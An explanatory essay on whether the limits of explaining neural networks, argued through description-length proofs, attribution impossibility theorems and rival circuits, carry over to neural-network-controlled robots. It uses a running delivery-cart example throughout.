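# Limits of explainability in AI, and whether they carry over to neuro-robots

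## The question, and what counts as a neuro-robot

Explainability research in artificial intelligence studies how to tell people why an AI system did what it did. An explanation is an account of the system's behaviour in a form that the person receiving it can use. Explainability matters most for neural networks, which underlie most current AI systems. A neural network's behaviour comes from millions or billions of numbers set by an automatic training procedure, not from code that someone wrote line by line. Some researchers hold that no account a person could follow will ever capture everything such a network does. Neural networks also control robots, and Khan and Olds (2023), in *When neuro-robots go wrong*, argued that the same limit applies to these robots. Whether it does depends on what the limit is and which robots are meant.

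### How a trained network computes

Picture a delivery cart with two sensors. One measures the distance *d*, in metres, to the nearest object. The other measures the brightness *b* of the floor, from 0 for black to 1 for white. A tiny network could work the brake:

distance unit = max(0, 1 − *d*)

floor unit = max(0, 0.2 − *b*)

score = distance unit + 5 × floor unit; the cart brakes if the score is above 0.

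Each unit, or artificial neuron, multiplies its inputs by fixed numbers called weights and adds a constant; the distance and floor units also replace any negative result with zero. The intermediate numbers the units produce are the network's activations. When the cart is on a dark mat in an empty corridor, with *d* = 3 and *b* = 0.1, the distance unit gives 0, the floor unit gives 0.1, the score is 0.5, and the cart brakes. In a real network, training, not an engineer, sets the weights. It starts with random weights, compares the network's output with the desired output on many examples, and adjusts the weights slightly after each one to reduce the error.

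With so few units, anyone can read the rule off the weights, but this stops working long before a network reaches a useful size. In *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, Lillicrap and Kording (2019) noted that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight and activation. Yet Lillicrap and Kording could not say how such a network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing at the weights, and they knew nobody who felt able to. The term "black box" is therefore slightly misleading, because the network's internals are visible. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes networks as structurally transparent, with inner workings that still escape understanding.

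Lillicrap and Kording found that we lack a compact description of trained neural networks. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody knows a similarly short way to evaluate a position in the board game Go, and the many books meant to condense the game have largely failed. A trained Go network may need a long, complicated description because good play does too. Lillicrap and Kording left open whether someone will find an intermediate language for describing such networks briefly or prove that none exists.

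Researchers disagree about how much of a neural network can be understood. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) argued that most single neurons have a readable meaning and that the field, Cammarata included, had misread the evidence to the contrary. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, an early language model; in 2023 he had interpreted only 1.7% of that model's neurons. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind replied that understanding some of what a neuron does will not guarantee a complete picture. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that the AI company Anthropic's team had shifted from its long-term aim of fully understanding network mechanisms to work likely to help safety within about eighteen months.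 Researchers can now read many parts of a network, but they cannot yet explain the whole of its behaviour.

### Kinds of explanation

Suppose someone asks why the cart stopped on the mat. A local explanation accounts for that one decision: "The floor reading was 0.1, and anything under 0.2 triggers the brake." A global explanation covers every possible input: "The cart brakes whenever an object is nearer than one metre or the floor is darker than 0.2." Both are faithful, meaning they match what the network computes. "The cart brakes when something is in its way" is shorter, easier to understand and usually right, but it is false in the case of the mat.

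That last sentence is still interpretable, meaning simple enough, and in familiar enough terms, for a person to follow. So an explanation can be interpretable without being faithful. The reverse is also possible, since a printout of a billion weights is completely faithful but almost no one could use it.

Large networks do not come with readable rules, so most explanations of them are post hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after training. LIME and SHAP are two common methods. LIME varies an input slightly, measures how the output changes, and fits a simple model that holds near that input. SHAP gives each part of the input a score for its contribution to the output. Neither method aims to describe everything a network does. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (Suzuki and Wang, 2026) defines a completely faithful explanation, which would have to meet two conditions. It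 must distinguish the system's behaviour from every other possible behaviour, and a fixed program must be able to use it to compute the probability of each output for any input, to any desired precision.

That is a very high standard, and people who argue over whether networks are explainable often use different standards. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to this difference. If an explanation only has to name the input features that support an output, networks can already count as explainable. If it has to describe the inner process, that claim is much harder to defend.

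### Two senses of "neuro-robot"

The strict sense of the word comes from neuroscience. Krichmar (2010), in *Neurorobotics*, listed four properties of a neurorobot:

- it performs a behavioural task;
- it operates in a real environment;
- it can sense that environment and act on it;
- its controller is a simulated nervous system whose design follows the brain's structure and dynamics at some level of detail.

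The controller is the part of a robot that turns sensor readings into movement commands. Krichmar gave two reasons for insisting on a real environment. First, a programmer who simulates a room has already decided where each object begins and ends, which solves part of the robot's vision problem in advance. Second, real rooms are noisy and rich in ways that would take enormous computing effort to imitate. Knoll and Gewaltig, in *Neurorobotics*, emphasized the closed loop, in which a robot's actions change what it senses next. Later lists were longer. Krichmar (2015), in *Krichmar CARL Overview 2015*, added a value system, which marks what in the surroundings matters to the robot, and Krichmar and Hwu (2022), in *Design Principles for Neurorobotics*, stressed learning and memory.

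Brain-modelled robots, the ones that meet the strict definition, are mostly scientific instruments. Krichmar describes a salamander-like robot that its builders used to test whether a model of the animal's locomotion circuits could produce both swimming and walking. These robots appeal to neuroscientists because an experimenter can examine every neuron and every change in a connection while the robot is behaving, which nobody can do with a live animal (Chen, Hwu and colleagues, 2020, *Neurorobots as a Means Toward Neuroethology and Explainable AI*).

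Khan and Olds start from a similar definition, machines whose architecture mimics aspects of the brain, but apply it more broadly. They count ordinary deep neural networks as brain-inspired algorithms, and the applications they cover range from prosthetic arms to automated driving. By that standard, nearly every robot controlled by a neural network is a neuro-robot. This is the broad sense of the term, and the one in which their argument matters in practice, because few people will ever encounter something like a robot salamander.

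The most important neuro-robots in the broad sense today run on vision-language-action models, or VLAs. A VLA is a network trained first on images and text from the web, then trained further to output robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) reports that most VLAs take in camera images and a written instruction, and that those that handle objects also take in the robot's own physical state. They usually output a short series of future movements at once. The first VLA, RT-2, appeared in 2023. Most recent ones have between 3 and 7 billion weights, which their designers did not arrange to match brain regions such as the hippocampus or cerebellum.

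Language models have also begun to control robots more directly, at least in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to a household-robot contest that used an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for 14 tasks. The agent had solved some tasks that the entry's own VLA could not.

Findings about one kind of robot may therefore be weak evidence about the other. The designer of a brain-modelled robot names its parts after brain regions and gives each one a function, while a VLA has billions of weights that it learns in training.

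### The argument of Khan and Olds

Khan and Olds do not set their argument out formally, but it has this shape:

1. Nobody can yet fully explain how the AI inside a neuro-robot reaches its decisions.
2. A neuro-robot depends on that AI to sense its surroundings and to act on them.
3. So nobody can yet fully explain what a neuro-robot does.

They support the claim about AI by arguing that existing post hoc methods give incomplete and unstable explanations, and that models people can read are less accurate. The legal duties they cite make the gap urgent but are not evidence that it exists.

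Khan and Olds write that AI "has yet to achieve explainability" and predict that neuro-robots will become more explainable as AI does. They expect LIME to be useful for robots once it runs faster. They also sketch a framework modelled on the way groups of brain cells store a memory, though they had not tested it. These passages describe a shortage of good methods in 2023. The claim that explainability is limited in principle, so that no future method could lift the limit, is much stronger and would need a different kind of support.

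Khan and Olds also use an unusual standard of success. They count a robot as explainable when the average person can grasp the basis of its behaviour. An explanation that satisfied every engineer could still fail that test, so part of what they call a limit of AI is a limit in what the audience can understand.

A side argument concerns the brain. Neuroscience has no complete theory of brain function, and the human brain has about 10¹⁵ synapses, so Khan and Olds expect trouble for machines built in its image. This is less worrying than it sounds. A brain-modelled robot does not contain a brain. It contains a simplified model, every part of which its makers specified or can record, and gaps in the theory of the human brain need not be gaps in the account of the model. (Recording everything is still not explaining it, as the trained networks show.)

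### Four things "limit" can mean

In this literature, a "limit" of explanation can mean any of four different obstacles, and Khan and Olds switch between them with little warning.

The most radical possibility is that no short faithful explanation exists. If the behaviour is complicated enough, any complete description of it will be too long for a person to take in, whatever the method. Suzuki and Wang work on this possibility, and they hold that an interpretable explanation must be short because people can read and remember only so much. Khan and Olds come closest to it when they remark that there is still no comprehensive understanding of how an AI system implements a decision. But a short faithful explanation could exist even if nobody has found one.

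A good explanation may also exist but take too long to compute. Khan and Olds mention a study that used LIME to explain why a robot had strayed from its planned path. LIME was slow, and it works best on a single decision, whereas a robot in changing surroundings makes one decision after another. The delay is a bigger problem for a person standing in front of the robot, who needs an answer right away, than for an investigator with a recording, who can wait a day.

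Several rival explanations may also fit equally well. If the delivery cart approaches a box half a metre away on the same dark mat, the box now adds 0.5 to the score and the mat adds 0.5, and either alone would have triggered the brake. "It stopped for the box" and "it stopped for the mat" are equally good explanations, and knowing every weight does not help us choose between them. Khan and Olds report a messier version of this problem in LIME and SHAP, which can return different explanations for the same input.

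Finally, people may be unable to use an explanation even if it is correct and arrives on time. Khan and Olds say that some explanations of robot navigation based on deep reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and reward, are too complex for non-specialists. Better teaching or a better display might help here, but would not help with the box and the mat.

### From the network to the robot

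Even a firmly established limit on explaining networks would not show that the same limit applies to robots. The network is only part of the robot, and what is true of a part is not always true of the whole.

We can sometimes explain a robot's behavior without fully explaining its network. Khan and Olds open their paper, which is about how hard such explanations are to find, with a Japanese hotel whose robots disturbed sleeping guests because the speech recognition software mistook snoring for a request. That explanation is accurate, and guests can understand it without knowing about the network's weights. An engineer trying to prevent the problem from recurring may also need to know why the software mistook snoring for speech, which requires examining the network.

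In other cases, understanding the network is not enough to predict what the robot will do. In the 1940s Gray Walter built small wheeled "tortoises" with a light sensor, a bump switch and a simple analogue circuit. Chen and colleagues recount how the machines looked strikingly animal as they steered towards lights, backed away from obstacles and returned to a lit hutch when their batteries ran low. Someone who understood the circuit completely still could not say where a tortoise would go without knowing where the lamps and furniture stood. Chiel and Beer later argued more generally, in "The brain has a body", for modelling the controller and the body together.

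The delivery cart has the same problem. It brakes on the mat, which keeps its sensor above the mat, so the brake stays on. Every decision has the same local explanation, a floor reading under 0.2. But an explanation of why the cart has been standing there for an hour has to include the mat and the fact that stopping keeps the cart on it.

Some of a machine's behaviours can require explanations that look further beyond its network than others do. Chen and colleagues describe a simulated insect that Beer's group built with an artificial nervous system. When the researchers disabled parts of its walking controller, they found that the network generated the fast gaits centrally, while the slow gaits depended more on sensory signals. The fast gaits can therefore be explained mostly by the network, but explaining the slow ones also requires describing what the legs were meeting.

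## Proofs that a short explanation must leave something out

Two papers try to prove that capable AI systems have no short faithful explanation, which would mean that no future method could find one. Both measure the length of an explanation by Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces a given thing.

The string "01" repeated a million times has two million characters, but its complexity is tiny because a one-line loop prints it. The results of two million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about two million bits, because no program much shorter than the list itself will print them. For a function, such as a rule that turns sensor readings into braking decisions, the complexity is the length of the shortest program that gives the right output for every input. Switching programming languages changes the complexity by at most a fixed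 amount, the length of a translator between the two languages.

No general procedure can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one existed, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. That program would produce a string that no program under a million bits can produce, which is a contradiction. In practice, writing a short program that outputs a network shows that the network's complexity is low, but it is almost never possible to prove that it is high.

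### The complexity gap theorem

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) treats an explanation as a simpler function *g* that stands in for the AI system *f*. The explanation counts as interpretable if its complexity stays below a threshold that people can handle. In the complexity gap theorem, Rao proves that any explanation clearly simpler than the system must give a different output from the system for at least one input.

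Suppose *g* has lower complexity than *f* but agrees with it on every input. Then *g* and *f* are the same function, so the shortest program for *g* also computes *f*. The complexity of *f* is therefore no greater than that of *g*, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem is nearly a tautology. Complexity is defined as the length of the shortest exact description, so any shorter description must be inexact. The theorem doesn't establish how complex any real network is or how many inputs the simpler description gets wrong. For example, "The cart brakes when something is in its way" is simpler than the delivery cart's full rule and fails on the dark mat, but nobody would notice the error in a warehouse without dark mats.

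### How often a short explanation fails

Rao's theorem on random functions goes further, because it addresses how often a short explanation is wrong. It covers functions that take *n* yes-or-no values and return one yes or no. Each function is a table of 2ⁿ answers, so at *n* = 10 it has 1,024 entries. Rao claims that if each entry is set by a separate coin toss, then with probability at least 1 − 2⁻ⁿ, every explanation of up to about 2ⁿ − *n* bits gets at least a quarter of the entries wrong.

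The proof works by counting. An explanation fixed before the coin tosses will match about half the entries by luck. By a standard bound, its chance of matching three quarters or more is at most e^(−2ⁿ/8). There are fewer than 2^(k+1) explanations of *k* bits or less, so the chance that any of them does this well is at most 2^(k+1) × e^(−2ⁿ/8). The proof works only if this product is tiny. Since e^(−2ⁿ/8) is about 2^(−0.18·2ⁿ), *k* must stay below about 0.18·2ⁿ, which is 185 bits at *n* = 10 (slightly fewer for the confidence level that Rao states). At Rao's printed limit of 2ⁿ − *n*, the product for the same *n* is about 2⁸³⁰, which is far above 1 and so doesn't limit the probability.

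The printed range is false as well as unproved. An explanation could copy out 600 of the 1,024 entries and give the more common answer for the other 424, which would make at most 212 entries wrong, or about 21%. It needs roughly 600 bits plus a short fixed program, whose length becomes negligible as the tables grow. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how far data can shrink when some errors are acceptable, puts the true threshold for large tables at about 0.19·2ⁿ. By the corrected theorem, most such functions have no summary that is under a sixth of the table's length and right three quarters of the time. That is close to the threshold, so the theorem is nearly as strong as it could be.

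However, trained networks are not random tables. Rao suggests that complex AI systems may resemble them in some regions of their input space but gives no example. The entries in a random table carry no information about each other, so training on some of them could not help a network predict the rest. A network that does well on new inputs must have learned some regularity, although that regularity might still need a long description.

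Apart from abrupt switches like the cart's brake, many robot controllers are closer to smooth functions, so a slight change in a sensor reading changes the motor command only slightly. Rao assumes a limit *L* on how fast the output can change and explains the function with a grid that divides the space of inputs into small cells and records one output for each. If *L* = 1, every input runs from 0 to 1, and the explanation may be off by up to 0.1, Rao's construction needs 5 cells for one input, 64 for two and about a trillion for ten.

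That shows a grid is enough, but it doesn't rule out a shorter explanation. Rao also claims a lower bound on the error of short explanations for every function whose rate of change stays under *L*. This is false for a function that always returns 0.5, which meets the condition and is explained perfectly by "always 0.5". The proof mistakenly treats *L*, which sets a maximum on how much the function varies within a region, as if it set a minimum. Even if the formula were correct, the necessary length would grow only in proportion to the number of inputs, not exponentially.

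We can prove a limit for the worst function in the class. If a function bulges up or down in each cell of a grid by slightly more than the error we tolerate, an explanation within that tolerance has to get the direction right in every cell. There are so many patterns of bulges that some need about one bit per cell to describe. The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so some smooth functions of many inputs have no short explanation, even an approximate one. Nobody knows whether a particular robot's network computes one of these functions.

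Explaining a single decision is easier. A smooth function barely changes close enough to one input, so a single number describes it well there. Rao claims that explanations also stay short for larger neighbourhoods, with their length growing only logarithmically. But the program in that proof looks up a value for each small region, and Rao doesn't count the space needed to store those values.

### Measuring the job instead of the network

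Suzuki and Wang avoid the problem of how complex a given network is by asking how complex its job is. Their result, from May 2026, covers every system that could do the job well, including systems that nobody has built. It relates three quantities:

- **Surprise** measures performance. If the system gave the right output a probability of 1/4, its surprise is 2 bits; if it was certain of the right output, its surprise is 0. In general, the surprise is −log₂ of the probability.
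- **Explanation length** is the length in bits of a completely faithful explanation, in their strict sense.
- **Conditional complexity** is the length of the shortest program that produces the right output when it receives the input.

The inequality is

average surprise + average explanation length + small terms ≥ average conditional complexity of the right outputs.

The small terms are about twice the logarithm of the explanation's length, and a constant.

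This limit holds because an explanation and a label are together a recipe for the right output. A program can use the explanation to compute how likely each output is, then assign short labels to likely outputs and long labels to unlikely ones. The right output's label is about as long as its surprise, which measures how unlikely the output is given the explanation. Together, the explanation and the label can't be shorter than the shortest recipe for that output.

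Suppose the right outputs have an average complexity of 10,000 bits and the system's average surprise is 2,000 bits. The explanation and its logarithmic term must then make up the other 8,000 bits. Ignoring the constant, that takes roughly 1,140 ASCII characters at 7 bits each, or about half a page, so the inequality is no obstacle at this scale.

This limit becomes a practical problem when a model is vastly more complex than its explanation. Suzuki and Wang estimate that a person who read without a break for a year would take in about 4 billion bits. A model with 7 billion weights, which is at the upper end for recent VLAs, takes up 56 billion bits at 8 bits per weight, so reading it would take about fourteen years. The same limit applies to explanations of a network's inner workings if its activations are treated as part of its output.

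Complex outputs do not always require a long explanation. For example, "every sequence is equally likely" completely describes the best possible predictor of 10,000 future coin tosses. The correct output has a complexity of about 10,000 bits, but its surprise under that predictor is also 10,000 bits, so the explanation does not have to account for any of the complexity.

Suppose the right output is always the same patternless string of 10,000 bits, like a very long password. A good system produces it with near certainty, so the output's surprise is close to zero, but the explanation still has to contain the string. Suzuki and Wang use a case like this to show that their bound can exceed any bound that counts only randomness. Their bound matters when an output is predictable only to someone who knows a long rule. If the rule is short, it can serve as the explanation.

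Suzuki and Wang leave partly faithful explanations to future work, but their inequality already applies to such explanations, because a rough explanation of one system, if it is precise enough to follow, is a complete explanation of some simpler system. In the example above, a 280-character explanation contains 1,960 bits. A system that did exactly what it describes would have an average surprise of at least about 8,000 bits, rather than 2,000. Someone who relied on the short explanation alone would predict the right behaviour much worse than the original system does.

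### Short descriptions that explain nothing

The constant that the example ignored may be large, because it includes the length of the program that interprets the explanation. That program can contain any amount of background knowledge. A person who hears "it put the cup away" knows what cups are and roughly where people keep them. If we count this knowledge as part of the interpreter, the explanation only has to supply what the reader lacks. A reader who knows enough might therefore need only a short explanation, even when the job is very complex.

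No one can calculate how complex a real task is, as Suzuki and Wang acknowledge. They hypothesize that tasks such as writing text have no short solution, citing how poorly text generation worked before large language models. Attempts to compress networks are the closest thing to a measurement. Lillicrap and Kording reported in 2019 that networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, did not easily shrink below about 100,000 adjustable numbers. But this may reflect the compression methods of the time as much as the task.

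The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to its complexity. In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 5.5 the rules of Go on a small board and had it write a network without any training. The network had 1.48 million weights and won 85–94% of its games against each of three weak, trained opponents. Claude worked in a Python session, so it could generate all the weights with code short enough for it to type out.

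Go also shows how little a short description may explain. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, started with only the rules and learned by playing against itself. If we fix the random seed (the number from which a program generates its "random" choices) and the order of every calculation, the self-play program will produce exactly the same network every time it runs. The program is a few screens of code, describes the trained network exactly, and meets Suzuki and Wang's definition of a completely faithful explanation. Yet it would be almost useless to a player who wants to know why the network chose a particular move, because rerunning the training would only give them the network's weights.

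So by Kolmogorov's measure a network like AlphaZero's is simple. When Lillicrap and Kording call Go hard to compress, they must mean that nobody can compress it into rules a person could apply at the board. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) notes that by the classical measures AlphaZero learned next to nothing, since the game's rules and the learning algorithm are both simple to describe. The paper proposes instead to measure the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract.

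Making a Go network's patterns useful to players takes separate work. Earlier methods could extract patterns, but *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) reports that these usually contained so many stones that people struggled to learn from them. The researchers developed a method that finds simpler patterns and went through the results with professional players.

None of this refutes Suzuki and Wang, who claim that an explanation must be short for people to understand it, not that being short is enough. But their inequality cannot be why Go networks are hard to explain. A likelier reason is the time it takes to get from the short program to an answer about a move. Their measure ignores computing time, which has limits of its own.

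The self-play trick also works for a robot controller trained entirely in a simulator, with the simulator's source code in place of the rules of Go. It doesn't give a comparably short description of a VLA, because an exact account of a VLA's training would have to include the images, text and robot recordings it learned from, and no known short program generates those.

### A factory cell and a home

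To apply the inequality to a robot, we have to decide what counts as one output. A whole run is a better choice than a single movement command. The input is then the starting scene and the instruction, and the output is the full sequence of commands. If each command consists of seven 16-bit numbers, the complexity of a single command cannot be much more than 112 bits, because a program can simply print it. At 20 commands a second, a one-minute run contains 134,400 bits, which leaves room for a complicated rule.

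Because the robot works in a closed loop, a complete explanation of a whole run has to cover the body and the room as well as the network. The inequality still applies, provided a computer could in principle simulate all three together.

Stable, arbitrary facts about a robot's surroundings make the explanation longer, but random noise does not make it much longer. If a wheel slips unpredictably, the later commands become harder for any system to predict. As with the coin tosses, this adds about as much to the surprise as to the complexity.

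The input to a robot in a factory cell can vary in only a few ways. Suppose the same kind of part arrives on the same belt all day. The camera may deliver hundreds of thousands of numbers per image, but if the part can only slide and turn on the belt, the images vary in just three ways. Rao shows that, for smooth functions, the length of an explanation depends on this smaller number. A good run is something like "move above the part, turn the gripper to match, close it, lift, and put the part in the tray". With the cell's measurements added, the rule might fill a page.

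The inequality therefore allows a factory controller that works well and has a short, complete explanation. Kundu found such controllers for simple simulated tasks. One network had never driven a car up a steep hill, but after Claude edited its weights it succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes. Another had left a lunar lander hovering, and after Claude's edits it succeeded in 85.6% of episodes. Claude also wrote networks from scratch, and on four of five tasks they beat networks trained for 100,000 steps. Every edited or newly written control network implemented a textbook controller.

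A network that does the job can still be complex. A VLA working in the same factory cell may have learned many behaviours for scenes that never occur there, and a global explanation would have to include them. But the engineer can use the simple controller instead.

That choice may not exist in a home. Lillicrap and Kording argue that much of what people know about the world is made up of peculiar facts that nobody could derive from a general rule. Their example is balloons, which are made of rubber or foil and are often held by children or clowns. A household robot would need to know many facts like these, for example that the family keeps its sharp knives on the top shelf, that a certain plastic lid warps in the oven, and that the grey blanket belongs to the dog.

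A single errand uses only a few of these facts, so the complexity of one run may be modest even in a home. The facts add up if the output is longer, for example everything the robot does in a year in response to a list of requests. Any robot that behaves well all year must have the relevant facts somewhere, and a complete explanation of its behaviour has to include them. Neither better explanation methods nor a different kind of controller would remove that requirement.

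The length of such an explanation depends heavily on the reader. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people know more than a megabyte of information about their own language. At the same 7 bits per character, a megabyte is about 250,000 words, or some 17 hours of reading. But someone who speaks the language does not need it explained, and the family already knows where its knives are. The explanation has to list the ways the robot's behaviour differs from what the reader would expect, such as a habit of braking on dark mats. Neither paper's theorems determine how long that list would be.

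### Capability, readability and error

Rao concludes from the complexity gap that no regulation can simultaneously pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can read, and negligible error in those explanations.

Rao's proof does not establish his claim that, for sufficiently complex systems, the error in a readable explanation is no longer negligible. Rao assumes that if capability has no limit, complexity has none either, so some systems will be too complex for any readable explanation to match exactly. By the complexity gap theorem, any such explanation must be wrong on at least one input. But the proof's lower bound on the size of that error is the smallest possible difference between the system's output and any other output, which need not grow with complexity. For a brake that is either on or off, the bound guarantees one wrong answer, perhaps in a situation the robot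 will never meet. For a steering angle, the smallest possible difference is practically zero. A regulator who averages the error over situations that occur in practice could reasonably call both errors negligible.

A system can also be highly capable without being complex. Given unlimited time, a short program that searched every possible continuation would play Go perfectly.

It is still true that some conceivable systems, such as the random tables, have no short explanation with a small average error. And if a job is complex enough, Suzuki and Wang's inequality rules out a short, complete explanation of any system that does it well, at least for a reader without the relevant background knowledge. A law that required a short, complete explanation of every AI system, however capable, would therefore sometimes be impossible to comply with. These results don't show whether any existing law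 requires this. These weaker claims are enough to support Rao's practical advice that regulators should state how much error they will accept and what the explanation is for, and should set different standards for different purposes.

Regulators could also ask for a justification instead of an explanation. *Justifiability and AI* (2026) distinguishes an explanation, which needs the reasons that actually led to a decision, from a justification, which needs only good reasons for it. The paper therefore concludes that people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

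A justification for a robot's action would meet some needs but not others. Suppose the delivery cart stops because its floor sensor reacts to a dark mat, just as a child runs out of a doorway ahead. The child's presence justifies the stop. But an engineer who knows only this justification doesn't know about the sensor's role, and won't expect the cart to stop on the same mat tomorrow when the corridor is empty.

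## Proofs about attribution, rival explanations and computing time

Description-length proofs show that complete explanations have limits, but someone whose robot has just stopped in a doorway rarely wants a complete explanation. They want to know which sensor reading made it stop, or what would have to change for it to move on. The answer could fit on one line, but short answers have other limits.

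### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

SHAP is an attribution method, which means it scores the inputs. Its scores estimate Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The calculation starts from a baseline input, replaces its values with the real readings one at a time, and records how much the output changes at each step. A reading's Shapley value is the average change it causes over all possible orders.

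In this example, the delivery cart is on the dark mat, half a metre from a box, and the baseline is a clear corridor with a pale floor. The cart brakes if it detects either hazard, while a stricter design brakes only if it detects both.

| Readings revealed | Original cart | Stricter cart |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Box only | 1 | 0 |
| Mat only | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

In the original cart, whichever reading comes first raises the output from 0 to 1 and the other adds nothing, so box and mat average ½ each. In the stricter cart, whichever comes last raises the output from 0 to 1, so they again average ½ each. But if someone takes the box away, the original cart stays where it is and the stricter one drives off.

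Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that this problem is general. Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, another popular method. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, when the inputs do not interact, each input's score depends only on its own part of the model. The theorem also assumes that the inputs vary continuously, that the baseline includes cases some way from the one being explained, and that the model could be any of a wide range of functions, including simple piecewise-linear ones. Neural networks easily meet the last condition.

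A model with one input shows why. Suppose a cart's speed depends only on the distance to the nearest object, and we want to know whether it would speed up if that object were slightly further away. Completeness alone fixes the score for distance as the current speed minus the average speed over the baseline. If the cart is moving at 1 metre per second and the average is 0.4, the score is +0.6. If we then change the cart's speeds only at distances far from the current one, so that the average rises to 1.6, the score becomes −0.6, although the cart would react to a small change exactly as before. We can pair any score with any nearby behaviour in this way, so we cannot infer the behaviour from the score. Linearity extends the argument to models with many inputs.

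For any rule that turns such scores into yes-or-no answers, the guaranteed rates of correct "yes" and correct "no" answers add up to at most 100%, which is no better than tossing a coin.

That guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so attribution methods might do better on trained networks. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tested whether the methods could tell if raising an input would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. LIME and the plain gradient, which measures the effect of a tiny change, sometimes did much better on tables of data. On images, every method was about as good as guessing. That is a bad sign for robots that see through cameras, though these networks were small classifiers, not controllers.

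A simple solution is to change the input and run the network again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculated that, for ten pixels and a model whose output changes no faster than its input, roughly 20,000 runs would reveal whether a 5% change in the pixels could move the output by more than 1%. The test would raise no false alarms and would catch over 90% of real effects. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs in the group, but 20,000 is manageable for a single movement command. It is much harder to run that many tests on a whole rollout, which is one complete attempt at a task. At 15 seconds each, 20,000 rollouts would occupy a real robot for three and a half days, so in practice this method needs a good simulator.

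Robots also tend to have overlapping sensors, which causes a different problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are collinear, meaning that one closely tracks another, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete (free of ties) at once. If a cart has two floor sensors side by side, one training run may produce a network that relies mostly on the left sensor, and the next run one that relies mostly on the right. A faithful ranking has to change with the network, and the paper finds that rankings flip up to half the time. Averaging over many trained networks gives a stable ranking in which the two sensors tie. That average is useful for studying the training data, but the tie may be wrong for the one robot an accident investigator has to explain.

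All of these results concern attribution scores. As Suzuki and Wang point out, Bilodeau's theorem does not limit explanations of other kinds.

### Several circuits for one answer

Another way to explain a network is to find a circuit, a subset of its units or connections that accounts for some behaviour. Researchers usually test a circuit by disabling everything outside it and checking whether the behaviour remains.

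More than one circuit can reproduce a network's behaviour. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a minimal example in which two units, A and B, each copy a yes-or-no input, and the output is "yes" if either unit is on. A alone reproduces the network's behaviour, and so does B alone. Preferring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, because they are the same size, and neither does any other preference that treats A and B alike.

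The number of rival explanations grows quickly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes a toy network of six units whose output always equals the second of its two inputs. By direct count, 16 of the 64 possible groups of units reproduce the network exactly. Five of those 16 contain no smaller group that works. One of the five is a single unit, and the other four are pairs.

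Méloux and colleagues (2025) looked for rival explanations in small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could list every candidate. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), they found several circuits with no errors, several interpretations of a single circuit, and several algorithms that matched the same network's internal causes equally well. The number of valid explanations rose sharply with network size.

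*Many Circuits* found structurally different circuits in language models with up to 1.4 billion weights, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) gives a proof of why large networks should have them. Suppose 40 components each add between −1 and 1 to a score. They form about a trillion possible groups, whose totals all lie between −40 and 40. If we divide that range into steps of 0.001, at least one step must contain the totals of more than 13 million groups. This count shows only that many groups have nearly the same total as each other, which is weaker than showing that they agree with the whole network. The paper's theorem establishes that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to the same behaviour, provided the network's decision has some margin, so that small differences in the score do not change the answer.

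Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, measured how often this happens in three language models with one to two billion weights. The models answered two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the country that has the Eiffel Tower. Yavuz used activation patching, which copies activations from one run into another, to give 12 neurons the values they had in a run on the first step alone. In 28 of 32 cases, the first step's answer ("France") became more likely than the final answer ("Paris"). Patching 12 random neurons never had this effect. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each set of 12 neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer on its own.

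Rival groups existed in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had low confidence, but in only 4 of the 13 where it had high confidence. Yavuz chose the cutoff between low and high confidence after seeing some of the results, so this pattern needs a new test.

Rival explanations matter more when they lead to different predictions. The circuits in *Many Circuits* were functionally interchangeable, so choosing one over another would not mislead an engineer. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) tested its own rival circuits and found that they were not interchangeable. Two explanations can also differ because one is more detailed. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) argues that we can compare interpretations only if we accept some non-uniqueness of this sort.

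Further experiments can sometimes rule out rival explanations. In the example with A and B, if the input is "no" and B is forced on, the network outputs "yes", but a circuit containing only A would output "no". Forcing A on instead rules out the circuit containing only B. The only circuit left contains both units, so it is larger than either rival. Similarly, when the cart stops on a dark mat in front of a box, it is better to say that either the mat or the box would have been enough to stop it than to name one of them.

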